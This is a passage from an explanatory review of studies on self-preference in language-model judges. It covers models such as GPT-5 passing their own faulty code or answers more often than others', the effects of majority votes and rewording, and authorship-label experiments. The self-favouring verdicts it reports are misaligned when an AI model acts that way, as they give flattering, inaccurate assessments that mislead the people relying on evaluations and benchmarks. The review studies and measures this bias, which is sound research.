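| Gemma-3-27B | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 13.9% | 9.0% |

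On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B are statistically significant. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, 1.47, but some of the weakest evidence. It wrongly passed seven of its own 32 failures, about two more than it would have at its rate for unrelated models.

LiveCodeBench gives stronger evidence, with eight ratios clearly above 1. Llama 4 Maverick ranks seventh by ratio but second by gap, at 20 points.

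On HealthBench, five ratios are below 1, so these judges passed their own failures less often than unrelated models' failures. Maverick's ratio is the lowest, at 0.71.

Pombal and colleagues also converted the HealthBench verdicts into scores out of 100. For each judge and each model, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all twelve models. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Gemma-3-4B overrated itself by 10.9. The results are mixed, although the paper describes a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves. Six judges overrated themselves significantly, and four underrated themselves significantly (GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-30B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B).

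Judges from other model families also gave some of the extra credit. The Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges gave Gemma-3-4B between 3.2 and 4.9 extra points, perhaps because judges that overlook many faults help weak models most. The two Claude judges gave GPT-5 one to two extra points. Subtracting these amounts leaves roughly six to eight points for Gemma-3-4B and three to four for GPT-5. GPT-5 led the next model by about eight points on the reference scores, so the extra points it gave itself did not affect its rank, but a bonus of that size could change the order of models with closer scores.

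### When the judge's family sits on the reference panel

Every judge's family had a vote in the HealthBench reference, which can hide bias. If a judge wrongly passes its own answer and its vote tips the majority, the reference also records a pass. The criterion is then not counted as a failure, so the judge's error does not appear in the data.

Suppose a judge on the panel assesses 100 criteria that its own answers truly fail and 100 that an unrelated model's answers truly fail. The other four panel members mark 80 in each set as failed and split two to two on the remaining 20, so the judge's vote decides those.

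| | Judge's own answers | Unrelated model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passed where the others agree | 10 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Wrongly passed where the others split | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| True false-pass rate | 25 of 100 (25%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Rate according to the panel | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 10 of 95 (10.5%) |

The true ratio is 1.67, but the panel's verdicts give 1.12.

Pombal and colleagues measured this effect by rebuilding the reference without the judge's family. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other ten ratios hardly changed, so Maverick's low ratio does not come from its own vote. The models outside GPT-5's family may have been wrong in some cases where GPT-5 was right.

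### Which criteria drew the most bias

To find out which HealthBench criteria encourage self-preference, Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts from 400 conversations. The regression predicts whether a judge is too generous, allowing for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The table shows how much a property multiplies the odds that a judge is too generous specifically when it assesses its own answer. The baseline for the themes is criteria with no theme.

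| Property | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 37.7 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

If a judge was too generous to unrelated models on 10% of the emergency criteria and had no other self-preference, a factor of 2.2 would raise the rate for its own answers to about 19%. The estimate for communication is too uncertain to rank the themes. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", and a judge is generous if it fails to report the fault. These criteria have only a small extra effect. Neither the length of a criterion nor whether it concerned accuracy, completeness or communication quality made a clear difference.

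### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

A strong model's remaining mistakes may be subtle enough to fool any judge. Pombal and colleagues found signs of this on LiveCodeBench, where they measured how easy each program was to judge by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. Programs with an average below 70% accounted for 65% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 19% of Gemma-3-4B's.

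They then recalculated the ratio among programs of similar difficulty.

| Judge | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.7 (9.9 to 19.3) | 14.7 (8.9 to 21.5) | 7.4 (1.5 to 15.6) | 0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.8) | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | 4.0 (1.5 to 7.3) | 7.4 (1.3 to 21.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.1) | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.9) | 2.8 (0.9 to 5.2) |
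| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 2.3 (0.8 to 4.5) |

GPT-5's ratio stays high in three of the four groups. In the easiest group it is zero because GPT-5 caught all of its own failures there, about 72 tests, so it doesn't approve its own code regardless of what is wrong with it. GPT-oss-120B's interval includes 1 in the two hardest groups shown, so difficulty could explain its leniency there. However, the paper's appendix includes still harder programs, and GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 8.4 on those with 40–50% accuracy.

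These intervals are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual tests as if they were independent, but each program had about 33 tests. One bug can make a program fail dozens of them, and a judge that overlooks the bug may wrongly pass them all, so GPT-5's 128 false passes could come from a few programs.

Matching on average accuracy is also imperfect because the average includes verdicts on passed tests. Suppose one program passes 27 of 30 tests, and every judge recognises the passes but misses all three failures. Another program fails all 30, and every judge catches 27 of the failures. Accuracy is 90% for both, yet the judges missed every failure of the first program and only a tenth of the second's. Strong models are more likely to write programs like the first, so some difference in difficulty remains within each group.

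On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues instead compared each judge only with unrelated models of similar overall quality. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so some of the ratios below 1 also depend on which models the judge is compared with.

### Favouring its own code, or repeating its own mistake

A false pass may simply repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug, as in the earlier example of GPT-5 misreading a task.

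Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer evidence for this explanation. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check solutions. The models tested as checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a model in the same family, and this tendency was stronger in models that solved more problems. They also accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions resembled the solver's, even if the two models came from different families. A bias towards solutions the checker wrote itself can't explain that last result, but familiar wording might.

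A model that checks its work while solving a problem can also be left with errors that it is bad at detecting. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, then detects and corrects 60. Its checking missed the other 40, so it will probably miss many of them again as a judge. Another model's errors have not been screened by the same checking, so the judge will catch more of them.

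Leniency towards relatives also fits this account. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures at 8.95 times its rate for unrelated models, and its own at 5.97 times. GPT-5's figures are harder to interpret. It passed failures by GPT-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, at 11.91 times its rate for unrelated models, which implies that it passed its own failures 1.7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's. But a direct comparison of the two models in the same paper gives 5.5 times. If the lower figure is right, much of GPT-5's leniency extends to its family, but if the higher one is right, most of it applies only to its own code.

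To help separate the explanations, an experimenter could take correct programs by GPT-5 and by other models and plant the same small bug in each, such as a loop that stops one step too early. GPT-5 did not make this mistake itself, so misunderstanding the problem should not keep it from finding the bug. If GPT-5 caught the bug equally often in all the programs, its leniency towards bugs it wrote itself would probably come from repeating the same mistakes when it judges. If it missed the bug more often in its own programs, then it judges them less strictly, either because they are familiar or because they are its own.

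*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) used a related design. It gave models identical errors, either in their own output or in text from outside, and most models corrected an error less often when it appeared as their own. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Because the errors were identical, a gap in the models' knowledge cannot explain the difference. The result may not carry over to judges, because a judge reads a finished answer in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* suggests that a new conversation removes the blind spot, but did not measure it directly.

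### Checklists compared with other formats

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open-weight judges assess the IFEval answers with all the criteria at once, with a single overall score, and by pairwise comparison. Every judge received the same criteria in every format. The researchers measured how often a judge overrated the losing answer in a pair, by calling it the winner or declaring a tie, and calculated the ratio from these rates.

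Self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other three formats. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when another model's answer is beside it. Checklists had no consistent advantage over a single score, and asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together.

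Ties may account for part of the difference. IFEval averages about 1.5 criteria per prompt, so a lenient judge often marks every criterion as met for both answers, which produces a tie. In the one-criterion format, 88% to 98% of the errors in favour of a judge's own losing answers were ties. If a judge is too generous to 90% of its own losing answers and 80% of others', the ratio is 1.13. If pairwise comparison produces fewer ties and the rates fall to 20% and 10%, the same ten-point gap gives a ratio of 2.

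Pairwise comparison also leaves more room for taste. In the programming tests of *Style, Not Self* (2026), when only one of two solutions had a docstring (a written description inside the function), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time, and still did so 76% of the time when both solutions came from other models. Such a preference is less likely to affect the verdict when the judge only has to check whether a function returns 7 for a given input.

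Broad criteria seem to help less. Ansari and colleagues had their eight medical judges rank answers to 100 questions without the usual five criteria, which included accuracy and completeness. The judges placed their own answers 1.26 positions higher than outside judges did. With the criteria, on the full set of 620 questions, the difference was 1.22. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design doesn't effectively control self-preference, but their judges could rank the answers in any order regardless of the scores they had given, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the checklist determines the result.

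### Majority votes

A common remedy for self-preference is to replace a single judge with a vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama 4 Maverick, and calculated how often it passed each member's failures compared with failures from models unrelated to that member. The first column of numbers below shows how often each member's programs passed their tests.

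| Member | LiveCodeBench tests passed | Member's own ratio | Committee's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

The vote reduced the ratio significantly for every member except Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, most ratios also fell (GPT-5's fell from 1.47 to 1.10), but no single reduction was significant.

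Leftover self-preference alone does not explain a committee ratio of 4.18, because GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, and at least two judges from other families must also have passed each failure that the committee let through. The committee's ratios mostly follow the members' programming ability, which suggests that they largely measure how hard each member's bugs are to find. If so, Maverick's own ratio of 1.34 understates its leniency towards itself, since the committee passed Maverick's failures only half as readily as those of unrelated models.

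Voting works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors, so judges from five companies may still all pass the same faulty answer.

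## Experiments that change the text or the author's name

A judge's own answer differs from a rival's in content, style and familiarity, and matching or regression can adjust only for the differences that someone has measured. Changing one of these features directly allows a stronger inference. If an experimenter changes only the wording or the stated author and the verdict changes, the content can't be the reason. However, as Zheng and colleagues noted, it is hard to reword an answer without changing its quality.

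### Training models to recognise their own summaries

The idea that judges favour text because they recognise it comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy.

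The researchers next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. The training had not improved the models' own summaries, since judges slightly preferred those written before it.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. They take this as evidence against simple confounders, but anything that moves both scores together, such as a change in position bias, could produce the same line. Before training, Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order changed, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%. Averaging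 the two orders pulls such a judge's scores towards 0.5 on both questions. If training makes the judge compare the summaries properly, and it labels the better one as its own, both scores will move away from 0.5 together.

The training may also have carried over from one question to the other. The two prompts open with the same instructions, so a model that has learned to pick out its own summary may also pick it when asked for the better one. This effect of training wouldn't explain why a judge without this training prefers its own text.

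The study has no independent measure of quality either, as the researchers acknowledge. Their indirect evidence is that any two models' self-preference scores add up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. The total of 1.2 means the two models disagree, each in its own favour, but it doesn't show which is wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues added a control for quality, GPT-4 supported its own losing CNN summaries less than it supported those of other models.

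### Is recognition a cause or a by-product?

A judge can favour its own text because it recognises it only if it can pick that text out, and models not trained to do this are often bad at it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most were right less than 90% of the time, the score a model would get by always answering no if one text in ten were its own. They did little better than chance at naming which of the ten models had written a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they thought best, so the claim of authorship followed from the preference.

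Models may still react to their own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were less uncertain about their next words after reading their own text than after reading other texts, even when every model wrote as a pirate or a scientist. The paper attributes this partly to how probable the text was under the model and partly to how much weight such text had in training. Such a reaction is hard to distinguish from familiarity.

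Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more lenient towards their own programs when they claimed to have written them. This finding has the same difficulty, because familiarity alone could produce such a gap. Suppose a judge has written 100 faulty programs and finds half of them predictable. It claims 40 of the 50 predictable programs and ten of the 50 unpredictable ones. It passes 60% of the predictable programs and 20% of the unpredictable ones, whether or not it has claimed them. It would then pass 52% of the programs it claimed and 28% of the rest.

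| | Predictable programs passed | Unpredictable programs passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed as its own (50) | 24 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 26 (52%) |
| Not claimed (50) | 6 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 14 (28%) |

The judge passes programs it claims as its own almost twice as often as those it doesn't, although its beliefs about authorship have no effect on its verdicts. Comparing verdicts on claimed and unclaimed outputs therefore can't establish that recognition causes leniency. An experiment would have to make the text harder to recognise and then check whether the verdict changes.

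### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with QuALITY, which has passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. Their main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. As a judge, it then saw the passage, the question and two answers, and said which was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

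DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was the correct one in only 66%. When a judge's own answer was wrong, claiming an answer as its own and voting for it had a correlation of 0.63.

One experiment used Llama-3.3-70B to replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, so that the judge would be less likely to recognize it. Harmful self-preference fell, and the judges became worse at identifying their own answers. The paper's appendix gives exact percentages for four additional judges.

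| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | After the swap | Identified its own answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The first two columns of figures cover only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, while the recognition figures cover all pairs. Even so, the table fits the recognition account poorly. Mistral-Small voted for its own wrong answer about 73% of the time but rarely identified its own answers when asked. It also gained the most from the swap, although its recognition hardly changed. A judge might recognise its own text without being able to report it, but then the explicit question about authorship doesn't measure that recognition.

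The swap seems to have barely changed the answers' quality. Thirty annotators made 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers and showed no detectable preference. If those judgments were independent, a test of that size would usually detect a split of 53% to 47%. Mahbub and Feng also had the judges assess the altered answers as third parties, and the judges' verdicts changed much less than when the altered answer was their own. A general loss of quality should have changed the verdicts similarly in both roles.

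This control does not rule out familiarity, because a synonym can raise an answer's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for another model. Suppose a 40-token answer contains two words to which its author gave a probability of 0.5 each, and the synonyms have a probability of 0.05. Swapping both words raises the answer's perplexity by about 12% for its author. For another judge that gave the original words 0.2 and the synonyms 0.1, the rise is only about 4%. Mahbub and Feng chose small word changes partly because methods for detecting machine-written text exploit this difference. A judge that rewards predictable wording would respond to the swap as they observed, even if it did not recognise its own text.

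The swap also makes a judge less likely to vote for its own answer when that answer is correct. When the researchers applied it to correct answers too, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The swap can hurt a strong judge more because more of its own answers are correct. If a judge's answer is correct in 66% of pairs and the swap lowers its support for its own answers by five points in all pairs, it loses 3.3 points of overall accuracy on those pairs and gains 1.7 on the rest.

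Changes in content are easier to check in programs because programs can be run. Mahbub and Feng took faulty MBPP+ solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, had Qwen3-Coder-480B restyle them, and discarded the 2% whose output on the test cases had changed. Each Llama model then judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by six rivals. Restyling raised accuracy in eight of the twelve pairings of judge and rival and left it unchanged in four, but the samples were small. The largest improvement was in Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. Those figures would fit a change from five of 22 programs to 12. The judge's recognition of its own code in those cases was 13.6% before restyling and 14.3% after, so a loss of explicit recognition does not explain the improvement. The new style may have made the bugs easier to see, but the experiment had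 no third-party judge to test that.

### Why self-preference came back

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference rose. If stylistic cues cause self-preference, removing the remaining differences in style should have reduced it further.

Mahbub and Feng infer that judges can also recognise and favour an answer by its meaning. The two answers still argued for different options, and the judge had earlier chosen one of them, so it might identify its own answer and favour it for that reason. A simpler reading is that the judge still rated its original option as correct. It would then vote for that option whoever had argued for it, and would also identify the answer as its own, because it is what the judge would have written. Mahbub and Feng themselves describe the judge as choosing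 the answer it agrees with.

Testing this would require an answer from another model that reaches the same wrong conclusion, and the paraphrasing experiment didn't include one. Roytburg and colleagues used this control and found self-preference in only three large judges.

Agreement explains why self-preference survives the paraphrase but not why it increases, since the judge held the same belief beforehand. The increase may occur because the judge's paraphrase is less persuasive than the rival's original wording. A judge that has misread the passage has to restate an argument it thinks is wrong, and it may leave out the detail that made the argument convincing. The human annotators checked the synonym swaps, so their verdicts don't show whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals. If a third model also preferred the rival's original text to the paraphrase, the increase would probably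 be due to the paraphrase weakening the answer.

The increase is also hard to explain by familiarity, because putting the correct answer into the judge's own words should have made it more predictable to the judge and brought it more votes.

Mahbub and Feng then put wording and belief in conflict by pairing the judge's original option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges (DeepSeek-V3 and the two Llama 4 models) became more willing to choose the correct option when their own reasoning supported it. The weaker judges shifted towards the option with the rival's reasoning. Mahbub and Feng interpret the first result as self-recognition, but differences in quality could explain both. Strong models probably write better reasons, so strong judges would prefer their own and weak judges would prefer their rivals',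 whether or not they recognised the author.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers to each AlpacaEval instruction in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel that supplied the gold label, then recalculated the DBG score, which is the gap between the win rate the judge gives its own answers and the win rate the panel gives them.

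| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* summarises the effect as a reduction of a third to a half, although the reductions in these four examples range from 30% to 61%. With 500 questions, the changes for the two large judges are smaller than the likely sampling error, but the fall of 11.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

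Its cause is less clear, because the DBG score depends on the panel as well as the judge. Suppose the panel gives Llama-3.1-8B 31% of the wins before rewriting, while the judge guesses and gives itself 50%, for a score of 19. If DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the model's clumsy answers and the panel now gives them 43%, the score falls to 7, although the judge is still guessing. Base models have no training in conversation, so a strong editor could well narrow the gap in answer quality between a small one and a large one.

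The researchers checked whether the rewrites preserved meaning. They used a text-representation model, gte-multilingual-base, to turn the original and rewritten answers into lists of numbers, then plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE. The two sets overlapped heavily, but the check covered only answers by the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, which is not in the table. Two sets can also overlap even if individual answers have moved within the plot, and a changed dose or a missing "not" may barely alter the numbers. Nor does the plot show whether the answers became better or worse.

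The fall in these scores need not conflict with the rise that Mahbub and Feng saw after paraphrasing. Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged over all pairs and used open-ended requests, where style can make up much of the difference between two answers. Mahbub and Feng looked only at pairs in which the judge had chosen the wrong option, so the answers still differed on the facts after their styles converged.

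### Changing who supposedly wrote it

Changing only the author labels keeps the text the same, so differences in content can't explain a change in preference. Panickssery and colleagues tried this briefly by adding correct or reversed labels to their pairs of summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label. The labels had no clear effect for the CNN articles or for Llama 2.

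*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* mainly tested the effect of changing the author label, using ten models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and the judges scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that had received nearly the same score without labels. They then presented every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

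These labels name no model, because a named label would mix self-preference with the effect of the named model's reputation. In earlier work by Saraf and colleagues, which the paper discusses, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

A selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own work than when it was labelled as another model's. Its real author made almost no difference (0.02 points). Six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more for work labelled as another model's.

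In a smaller follow-up, judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The self-label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. If judges simply favoured work labelled as their own, all three scores should have risen. The label may instead change what a judge expects of a proposal, for example that it will be original and hard to carry out.

The label effect poorly predicts how a judge scores without labels. Qwen3.6-35B had the largest gap between the two labels, at 0.65 points, yet in the unlabelled test it scored its own selections 0.90 points below those of other models. Its selections may have deserved the lower score.

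### Attitudes to a model's name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied models' attitudes to names, without any answers to judge. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to put one name beside each word. A score of 100% means the model put its own name beside every good word and the rival's beside every bad one, and 50% means no preference. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the public website and through the API, the interface for programmers.

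| Condition | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| API, no identity given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| API, told that it is ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| API, told that it is the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference disappeared in the API, apparently because GPT-4o had no information there about which model it was. A one-line instruction giving it an identity restored the preference, which followed a false identity as readily as a true one. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent and showed no clear preference between the two names when told that it was GPT. Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as telling it that it was ChatGPT, so exposure to the name is not enough to produce the preference.

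Lehr and colleagues argue that models associate "self" with "good", and that this is more than role-play because instructions to be neutral hardly weakened the association. But developers train these models to be helpful assistants, so a model may simply have learned to associate the assistant with good qualities, and may then extend that association to whatever name its instructions give the assistant.

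The preference also affected more realistic decisions, though less strongly. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT and dismissed Gemini 5.17 out of 7, and a candidate with the opposite views 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the same candidates 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 comparisons of candidates and products, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

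These findings matter for any evaluation that names the authors or asks a model to assess "your own draft", but they do not explain self-preference in unlabelled text. GPT-4o had no measurable preference for its name when accessed through the API, as researchers usually do when they use models as judges. Lehr and colleagues also note that a model might consider a certain style good and write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author. It would then prefer its own answers without having any attitude toward itself.

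Without labels, the size of any such effect would depend on how well the judge could infer the author from the text. Suppose a judge attributes to itself 60% of its own texts and 40% of other models' texts, and these attributions change scores as much as explicit labels do. The 0.43-point label effect would then give the judge's own texts an average advantage of about 0.09 points. If the judge identified authors no better than chance, its own texts would get no advantage.
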